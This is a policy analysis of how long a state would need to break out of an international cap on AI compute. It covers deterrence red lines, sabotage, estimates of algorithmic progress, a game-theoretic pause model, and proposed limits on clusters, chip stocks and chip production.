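MIRI thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state can proceed in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and they can add capabilities after training. A foreign government has to judge this from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could force a rival to accept inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, because the state making the threat would need the inspections to know when to carry it out.

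Wildeford and Delaney make a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A state can see a missile launch and knows at once that it has to respond. No single event in AI development is as clear, and even a project that a rival can see may be hard to assess.

Hendrycks replied that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a usable red line, and that such a recursion "would likely take months" and be visible enough to disrupt. Another defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The defender thought visibility was adequate for now because security at AI companies is terrible and there are few frontier data centers, but said states would have to work to keep it that way. For example, they might agree to keep compute centralized,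 or threaten any rival that starts building a large data center underground.

These replies help explain why a state might be able to see a recursion. They don't establish that the recursion would take months, and neither Hendrycks nor the critics offer a calculation. MIRI's answer is to move the red line back to something easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centers. A cap on civilian compute is a red line of this kind. Rivals would only have to confirm that a state has more chips than it agreed to, not what it intends, though this doesn't help if the state breaks out while staying under the cap.

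### Deciding and acting

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not specify the response. The Iran deal is still the best guide to how much time a response needs. Its target was one year, and JINSA's minimum was about two months. Both figures combine several steps and come from a case in which governments had spent years planning their response.

Deciding to attack an AI project could be harder. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centers as highly abnormal. Leaders would need to be very confident that the project was close to success and would be decisive. They would also have to consider retaliation. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A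 rival could also mistake a threat for a bluff.

Governments could save time by deciding in advance what they will do if a rival crosses a line. But this takes away the chance to correct a false alarm, and it makes the most sense when it is easy to check whether the rival has crossed the line. Leaders could more safely commit to responding to an extra million chips than to a vague report of a breakthrough.

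An attack might be quick, but it has to stop the project for long enough to matter. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do this. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier copy if an attacker corrupts the run. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are more varied and more widely distributed than those centrifuges, and their owners could switch them off before an attack spread to all of them. Missiles also have trouble reaching enough targets. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere.

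MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises in which players represented the United States and China. They often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides usually continued more slowly. MIRI's author had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. The author warns that this is a limited sample, and players in a game may not behave like governments. Still, the exercises suggest that *R* should include time for a first attack to fail. The escalation ladder adds to that time, because rivals are supposed to try milder measures first and see whether they work.

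Sabotage that only partly succeeds still gives rivals some time. If it delays a project by two months, they have two more months to prepare the next attack, so they may be able to start before they have prepared every attack they need. But the owner also learns from each attack and may disperse or protect the remaining chips.

### How long should breakout take?

A September 2026 proposal, published ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, adapts the Iran deal's method to an AI pause and calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. The author wants an actual breakout time of one year, because governments and other large institutions move slowly, and doubles or triples it to allow for error. If the actual time is a third of the estimate, an estimate of three years still leaves one year, whereas an estimate of one year would leave four months.

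The author measures breakout time, the time needed to build a dangerous system, from the most capable models the pause would permit. Existing models already help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system would probably go faster than the fifth before it. States could lengthen breakout time by allowing fewer chips or only weaker models. The author suggests that permitting GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as risky as permitting an older, weaker model with twice as many. Because full automation of AI research may be only a year or two away at the current pace, the author favors destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, and reducing the limits further if better methods leak. The author also counts the ability to carry out a biological attack as dangerous, which is a lower threshold than the ability to dominate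 other states.

The next table compares the targets. The caps follow from the worked example, in which the project needs 10²⁸ FLOP. The last column gives the breakout time at the same cap if the project needs only a tenth of that compute.

| Target | Source | Cap per state | Breakout time if 10²⁷ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | JINSA's minimum for Iran | 4.8 million | 6 days |
| 180 days | Worked example | 1.6 million | 18 days |
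| 1 year | Iran deal | 790,000 | 37 days |
| 2 years | September 2026 proposal | 400,000 | 73 days |
| 3 years | September 2026 proposal | 260,000 | 110 days |

The proposal's margin covers a twofold or threefold error in the estimated size of the project, but that estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more. With a tenfold error, even the three-year target leaves less than four months. That might be enough if inspectors notice within a month and governments have prepared their response, but it is far less than the year the author wanted. The three-year cap is already severe, since it would leave the whole United States with fewer chips than Colossus 1 alone, a cut of about 98 percent from what it has now.

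Other writers fear a much faster breakout. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which an AI system becomes superintelligent in "minutes, hours, or days". MIRI also thinks a recursion could plausibly finish before rivals could identify it and respond. If the last stage is that fast, two-week reports would come too late, as would any decision that needs a meeting of heads of government. If a recursion took months, as Hendrycks estimates, rivals would have time to respond, though not much. In a three-month recursion, they might take three weeks to notice, leaving ten weeks to confirm, decide and act.

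A target of two or three years doesn't necessarily conflict with these fears, because it covers the whole path from permitted models to the decisive system, and a takeoff in days would be only the end of that path. How much warning rivals get depends on whether they can see the earlier part. If the state first has to assemble extra chips or train a clearly forbidden model, rivals could act months before the dangerous stage. If it already has a model close to automating AI research and enough chips to run it, there may be no earlier part to see. The regime would then need to keep permitted models further from automating AI research, because even a very low cap on chips could not turn days into a year.

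## How does warning time change as chips and algorithms improve?

A breakout target of two or three years soon becomes inaccurate because it depends on how many chips a state has and how much computation its project needs, and both are changing quickly. If an agreement limits what states may train but lets civilian compute grow, rivals lose warning time even if every state complies.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking breakout

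Let *P* be the computing part of breakout time, leaving out conversion time. If a state's compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the FLOP needed for the project fall by a factor *a*, then after *t* years

*P*(*t*) = *P*(0) / (*g* × *a*)ᵗ.

If compute doubles every six months, or fourfold a year, and the FLOP needed fall threefold a year, *P* shrinks twelvefold a year. A computation that takes 180 days now would take 15 days next year and about 30 hours the year after. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gets nearly the same rate by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute".

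Doubling every six months is a little faster than the world's recent pace. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. It also puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in early November, up from the 1.1 million projected for July. Under the worked example's assumptions, that site could now perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 193 days instead of 263.

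Freezing compute sets *g* to 1 but does not change *a*, so the 180 days still become 60 after a year and 20 after two. Under a fixed cap, warning time would shrink by two-thirds every year, even with a fairly low estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

### How fast is the requirement falling?

The threefold rate comes from research on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses it, along with a 3.5-fold rate for the whole development process, but warns that estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain. Most other recent estimates are higher.

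Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Among models that a developer trained with the same methods and data, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*.

Better methods raise *b*, so a developer needs less compute for the same capability. For frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The least certain input is *k*, which comes from three families of Meta's Llama models with four models each. One family implies a fourfold yearly decline and another implies a twentyfold one. The full range of estimates for the yearly factor is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues used the models with the best methods at each date instead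 of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. This is probably the best single number for planning a cap, because it is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. If compute also grows fourfold a year, *P* would shrink 40-fold a year, from 180 days to 4.5 after one year. If compute is frozen, *P* would fall from 180 days to 18 over the same year.

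MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end of published estimates. It measures how quickly later models reach a capability that someone has already achieved, so its rate is most relevant to a state copying its rival. The rate probably overstates progress toward a decisive system that nobody has built, because a pioneer, unlike a copier, has no stronger model's outputs to train on.

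The tenfold figure is also doubtful. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would mean the later model used compute a million times more efficiently. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better training data could account for much of the gap. Tuning models to do well on benchmarks would also make progress look faster than it is.

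### Would algorithms keep improving under a cap?

Measured progress may also have been fast because some methods save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. This explanation matters more for a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times.

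Developers who adopt such a method once and then keep enlarging their runs will seem to discover better algorithms every year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that without growth in FLOP the apparent gains would have been much smaller. In the same research, gains that did not depend on scale totaled only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or less than 10 percent a year. Freezing compute might therefore also slow algorithmic progress, which would make a fixed cap last longer than the arithmetic above suggests.

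Planning on 10 percent would be a mistake, though. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for frontier models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Gains from better data may not depend on scale in the same way, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. A state that breaks out could also run a much larger computation than the regime had allowed, and immediately get the large-scale gains from methods researchers found during the pause.

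Much algorithmic research needs very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis finding that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. No plausible cap on national compute would prevent that work. Testing whether an idea still works at scale takes far more chips, so a cap would hinder the later stages of research more than the early ones.

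Automated research could make the decline faster even with compute frozen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress accelerates indefinitely if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research each chip supplies on those tasks both grow fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that research per chip, which depends mainly on efficient inference, grows about 2.5-fold a year, almost exactly the rate needed. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything above 2 sustains the acceleration.

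Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The paper cautions against reading this as a 49 percent forecast, and its model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a cap would make scarcer. But the simulations show that a government can't assume a steady threefold or tenfold decline just because the number of chips has stopped growing.

### A cap that falls over time

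The largest safe stock of chips is proportional to the FLOP the project needs, so a cap has to fall at the same rate as that requirement to keep breakout time constant. The table starts from the worked example's cap of 1.6 million H100-equivalents and breakout time of 180 days.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Basis | Breakout after 1 year, cap fixed | Breakout after 2 years, cap fixed | Cap that keeps 180 days after 2 years |
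|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Gains that don't depend on scale | 164 days | 149 days | 1.3 million |
| 3-fold | Older pretraining estimate | 60 days | 20 days | 180,000 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 30 days | 5 days | 45,000 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 18 days | 2 days | 16,000 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's catch-up estimate | 3 days | 1 hour | 450 |

At the tenfold rate, governments would have to retire nine-tenths of the remaining chips every year. Satellites can miss sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the cap would fall to that level in 2.2 years at the tenfold rate or 4.6 years at the threefold rate. After that, a single site too small for satellites to find reliably could finish the project in 180 days.

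Scher and Thiergart make the same point about monitoring. At the threefold rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later, so inspectors have to monitor a growing share of the world's chips or start with a very large one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, extends the trend to the point where one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model and governing AI through compute no longer works. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can tighten a cap that turns out to be too loose, but researchers will still know the methods they have already discovered.

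Barnett therefore thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some limits on research. Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support such limits, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors, and AI systems that review a developer's code. Probably tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

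If progress slowed in proportion to a 90 percent cut in researchers, a tenfold yearly decline would become about 1.26-fold. A fixed cap would then still give 143 days of warning after a year, instead of 18. The benefit would probably be smaller, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so losing 90 percent of them would remove less than 90 percent of the discoveries. AI systems that do research are also easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers. Still, an imperfectly enforced limit on research could preserve more warning time than another large cut in chips.

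### Gan's clock

The calculations so far treat breakout as one long computation. Gan's model of a pause instead tracks research in both countries, with the cheating follower starting six months behind the leader. Capability is measured on a scale from 0 (an AI that automates machine learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain). At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and the second half of the scale takes only about three of those months because better models speed up research.

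The speed of research is proportional to the square root of the compute devoted to it, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Gan calls this square root the research capacity. With compute doubling every six months, research capacity doubles every year. Adding chips therefore helps less than it does in the static formula for breakout time, where four times the chips finish the work in a quarter of the time.

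The follower also learns from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × capability gap.

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader's work. In the calibration, *δ* closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, and the follower increasingly has to rely on its own slower research. If that research ran at a constant speed *s* and the gap started at *G*, catching up would take

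ln(1 + *δG*/*s*) / *δ*.

This is why a follower only six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The follower would take those 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day of the pause. Chips keep accumulating while both countries comply, so a follower that starts cheating later has more of them. It would need 8.61 months to catch up after one year of compliance and 5.74 after two, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed. If inspectors took ten months to detect a violation, that would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

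Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. Detection can take no longer than this window if the response is to work. The main example assumes an instant restart, so the window equals the catch-up time.

### What countries would pay for monitoring

A country might still cheat if it expects to get away with it, and both countries might refuse an agreement if monitoring costs too much. Gan combines the two problems in a game with four outcomes for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful breakout 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6.

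Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover cheating, in findings per month, and *w* the response window. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheater who is caught ends up in the open race. Cheating is therefore unattractive if

e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which means that *mw* has to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, deterring a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

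| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Voluntary cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting has the same effect. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause, which would make cooperation more valuable and, in one illustration, extend it to month 25.5.

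Deterrence in this sense is much weaker than reliable warning. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to deter cheating because the cheater gains fairly little from success and loses a lot if caught. By this report's calculation from Gan's figures, a breakout on the first day would still succeed about half the time even if both countries paid as much as they were willing to. A government that sees a rival's breakout as a threat to its survival would probably not accept those odds.

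### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in the main example is weak. At equal capability, its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. A stronger follower shortens the window considerably. If a follower still trails by six months but gets only 41 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, catching up takes 7.6 months at the start, and cooperation ends at month 2.5.

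A follower that has as much compute as the leader but gets no help from diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. That is more than the countries will pay for, so the agreement never begins. It could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

If the two countries are equal in capability, whichever cheats is ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. Gan therefore asks how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Let *Δ* be that lead, measured as the progress made in the first *Δ* months of full-speed development, and let *γ* be the monthly growth rate of research capacity. After *t* months of the pause, the window is

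*τ*(*t*) = (1/*γ*) × ln[1 + (e^(*γΔ*) − 1) × e^(−*γt*)].

Warning time equals *Δ* at the start and shrinks toward zero as compute grows. With a decisive lead of 12 months, cooperation ends at month 12.4, and warning time falls to 3.86 months by month 24. With a decisive lead of six months, warning time is too short from the first day.

### What slower growth would buy

The same formula shows how a cap on compute growth affects the warning window between equal rivals. The table gives the window two years into a pause, assuming a decisive lead of 12 months. The 3.86-month figure is Gan's, and the other windows are calculated for this report.

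| Growth of compute during the pause | Window at month 24, lead measured at that growth rate | Window at month 24, lead held at its original size |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 3.86 months | 3.86 months |
| Triples every year, as in 2025 | 4.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 6.5 months | 7.7 months |
| No growth | 12 months | 17.3 months |

The middle column applies the formula directly. But when compute grows more slowly, 12 months of progress adds less capability, which makes the decisive lead smaller. The last column corrects for this by requiring the same advance in capability in every case. In both columns, halving the growth rate adds roughly three or four months to the window, and stopping growth adds at least eight.

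Halving growth would also let cooperation last until about month 22 instead of month 12.4, or until month 28 if the lead stayed at its original size. With no growth, the window would never shrink, so cooperation would not end for lack of time.

These gains also assume that methods stand still, because the model has no outside source of better algorithms during a pause. If the chip stock were frozen but better methods tripled the research each chip could support every year, the effect would be roughly the same as tripling compute every year, and the window would be about five months at month 24. At a tenfold rate, it would be about two months. A growth cap without limits on research could therefore lose most of the warning time it was meant to preserve.

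Keeping methods secret also helps against a weaker follower. When Gan halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, its initial catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. At least in this calibration, better security at the leading laboratories adds more time than slower growth in the follower's compute, though the model doesn't include the costs of either measure.

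### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan chose the four payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, without data on what governments would accept, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long an agreement would last. If the follower expected 40 percent of control over the outcome of a race instead of half, it would have less to gain from cooperation, and cooperation would end at month 2.9. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the share of progress due to diffusion is derived from those numbers rather than measured.

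In the scenario behind the calibration, a race from the start of the pause has an assumed 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A regime based on sabotage would not depend on the leader's willingness to race, but there are doubts about whether sabotage works.

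The most disputable assumption is what counts as a decisive breakout. The main example counts the follower's temporary lead as decisive, although the leader would still finish first. Between equal rivals, cooperation never starts if a six-month lead is decisive, but it lasts until month 22.8 if a breakout has to cover the whole 18 months of development. Under any definition with a positive window, cooperation eventually ends if compute keeps growing.

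## Which limits have been proposed on clusters, chip stocks and inference capacity?

Most people who have proposed limits on compute want to stop anyone from building superintelligence for years or decades. Longer breakout time is usually a side effect of their plans, and some barely lengthen it. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal, is the exception because its goal is a breakout time of two to three years. Some proposals limit the number or speed of chips that work together, others limit how many chips anyone may own or make, and a few limit what people may do with finished models.

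### Cluster size

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the strictest limit on clusters. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, Scher and colleagues wanted rules that ordinary individuals would never break. Companies could keep running today's models in the monitored facilities, but they could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and would need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP.

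The cluster limit reinforces the training ban. Under the worked example's assumptions, 16 chips would need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years with 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the ban limits computation because governments can set and enforce such a limit in advance. They would rather limit what a model can do, but they can only learn that after someone has trained it, when it may be too late to contain it.

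The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Inspectors would at first have permanent physical access to the chips, while intelligence agencies and police searched for undeclared ones. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

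Scher and colleagues discuss breakout time as a possible weakness of the agreement, though preserving it is not the agreement's stated aim. A country that openly abandoned the agreement would still have its chips and might complete a breakout quickly. If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to keep existing AI services available, and they are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

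The 16-chip limit triggers monitoring but doesn't reduce anyone's stock of chips. The United States could keep all of its 14 million H100-equivalents in monitored buildings, then leave the agreement and complete 10²⁸ FLOP in 20 days. The limit mostly lengthens breakout time for a covert project, which has to use small clusters or risk discovery.

A covert project could try to evade the limit by spreading one training run over many small sites. The agreement forbids this, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But MIRI concedes that the ban would be hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

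Large training runs usually need fast interconnect, but newer methods work over much slower connections by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine results. This wastes some computation because the copies drift apart. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the project may have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

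In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, MIRI researcher Rahman (2026) uses a model calibrated to published experiments to estimate how much compute is wasted by splitting training across sites. Rahman assumes that every site stays within the 16-chip limit, that the sites communicate over home-quality internet connections, and that a run takes at most two years. The waste grows with the number of sites, from modest with a few to severe with thousands. The hardware for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost a couple of million dollars, and for 10²⁶ FLOP it would cost billions. The larger run would still produce a model only about as good as one trained normally with a fifth of the compute. The same chips in a single cluster could do 10²⁶ FLOP in weeks.

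So distributed training seriously threatens a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it threatens breakout time much less in the worked example, where the project needs a hundred times more computation than Rahman's largest run. The threat grows if *F* is 10²⁵ or if better algorithms lower it to that. Rahman's extrapolations are also typically pessimistic, so a real project might do better. So far, though, the largest successful decentralized run has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

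Rahman would amend the agreement to make owners register clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing speed. A project that stayed below both limits would have to use more sites or train a smaller model. Rahman also recommends tracking chips, examining financial records and encouraging whistleblowers, because a project with thousands of sites has to buy a lot of equipment and employ people to maintain it.

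States that break out openly can use better connections than home internet. Rahman cites an illustration by Sevilla and Troynikov in which 23 large data centers, joined by 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable, train a single model using 10 gigawatts of power. Ten gigawatts is enough for roughly 10 million H100-equivalents, or more than 400,000 per site. A limit of half a million chips per site would therefore add little to breakout time, unless the state still had to lay the cables and doing so took a long time.

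A US reporting rule had a similar gap. From October 2023 to January 2025, an order by President Biden required companies to report any single data center capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s at the worked example's speed. The law firm Fenwick warned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that developers might train frontier models across several smaller sites without triggering the rule. Limits on the links between chips would address this more directly than limits on the number of chips in a building.

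### Processing speed

Early proposals for a global cap limited only the size of a training run. *Taking control* (2023) recommended banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and having an international body revise the number as methods improved. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Andrea Miotti helped draft, put the idea into treaty articles and added a second threshold above which states would regulate AI development without banning it. Both proposals would leave the chips in place, so they would do little to lengthen breakout time.

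A speed limit affects breakout time more directly because it determines how long a forbidden run would take. Miotti and colleagues later published *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose first phase is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and processing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. Under the worked example's assumptions, a cluster at that speed would take eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP.

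The eight-year figure is inferred from the two thresholds and holds only if the clusters stay separate. A state with a hundred clusters at the limit would have a million chips. If it could link them efficiently, it would finish in about a month.

Koopmanschap and Barten list a second speed limit, of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the limit applies to the computation per second used to run one AI system, not to a data center. A data center could be any size, and a developer could finish a permitted training run of 10²⁷ FLOP as fast as its chips allowed. With 14 million chips, that would take two days.

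| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval or reporting for training above | Ban on speeds above | Monitoring, licensing or reporting for speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
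| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s per AI system (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per AI system (1,000 H100s) |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and for Al Ramiah and colleagues come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The H100 counts assume 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues, like the others, want to prevent catastrophe from frontier AI.

Keep the Future Human, the website for Aguirre's essay, argues that capping both the computation that goes into a model and the speed at which it runs would probably prevent runaway superintelligence, which is Aguirre's stated aim. The counting rules are stricter than in most proposals. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the original model's training, and the total for a small model trained on a larger one's outputs includes the larger model's training. A developer therefore couldn't get past the 10²⁷ FLOP cap by splitting training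 into smaller steps. But trial models that people decide to discard don't count, so a project could use far more than 10²⁷ FLOP on experiments.

The countries that host AI systems would enforce Aguirre's limits. Companies would at first send regulators a good-faith estimate of their computation every quarter, and later attach cryptographic proof of the computation to each output. Aguirre compares the hardware controls to Apple's ability to lock a stolen phone remotely, and acknowledges that a country with this system would come close to nationalizing computation. This is a problem for deterrence because the government that enforces the limits on its own companies is also the one its rivals expect to break out, and it could exempt itself unless other countries shared control.

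### Chip stocks and production

*AI breakout time* proposes a limit on how many chips each owner may have, which is the proposal closest to the cap in the worked example. The author thinks a fixed number would be a poor rule by itself and wants an authority to adjust the limit together with the rules on which models are permitted. For example, if someone released a model stronger than the rules allowed, the authority would lower the limit.

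The limit applies to each "entity", which makes sense if the danger is a rogue company. But a government can take chips from every company on its territory. If the limit were 100,000 chips per company, 17 companies at the limit would exceed the 1.6 million chips that the worked example allows a whole country. Deterrence between states therefore also needs a limit on each country's total.

Limits on each owner could still slow the research that makes breakout faster. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) compares caps on hardware with caps on the total operations an AI developer or researcher may perform in a given period. If past trends continue, half of the new methods in 2028 will take more than about 1,000 H100s to develop. A limit of 1,000 chips per owner might put those methods out of reach, even in a country where 1,600 owners held 1.6 million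 chips in total. This would slow the fall in *F*. However, owners could pool their chips, and a government that wanted the research done could organize it.

Limits can also depend on who owns the chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book on the extinction risk from superintelligence, would allow only member countries to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. This would lengthen breakout time for countries outside the treaty, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the chip stocks of the United States or China if both joined.

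Production is easier to control than use. An owner can change what a chip does within a day, so inspectors enforcing a limit on use have to watch every large data center all the time. Making an advanced chip requires equipment and components from very few companies:

- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, with optics that only Carl Zeiss in Germany can produce.
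- TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

*AI breakout time* points out that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to build its own supply chain. It also suggests that inspectors could let factories keep making phone chips while checking that they made no AI chips.

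Koopmanschap and Barten find that six of the eight proposals they compare would track chip production, but only two, by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would cap it. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if no new chips can escape, inspectors only need to find those already hidden when the agreement began.

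Thieves can still take chips in transit, and a small theft matters more as the compute needed for a dangerous project falls. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories are infeasible for frontier chips today but could become feasible if simpler chips were enough. Even then, a secret factory would be larger and easier to find than a secret data center. Cooperation from the United States and its allies isn't enough, since Scher counts the Chinese company SMIC among the few that can make cutting-edge chips.

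*If Anyone Builds It* calls for a complete halt to AI chip production and says this would be simple. It may be technically simple, because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a halt is feasible, but they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could be formidable for an industry this profitable. A milder production cap could allow some growth each year, perhaps divided among companies through tradable permits.

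The website aims to prevent superintelligence, and a halt would preserve breakout time only at the level it had already reached. If the American stock has grown 2.6-fold since the end of 2025, a halt at the end of 2026 would freeze the time needed for 10²⁸ FLOP at about eight days instead of 20. The stock would shrink slowly as chips wore out. If the United States lost a fifth of its chips each year, its stock would take almost ten years to fall from 14 million to 1.6 million, and better algorithms could cancel the benefit well before then.

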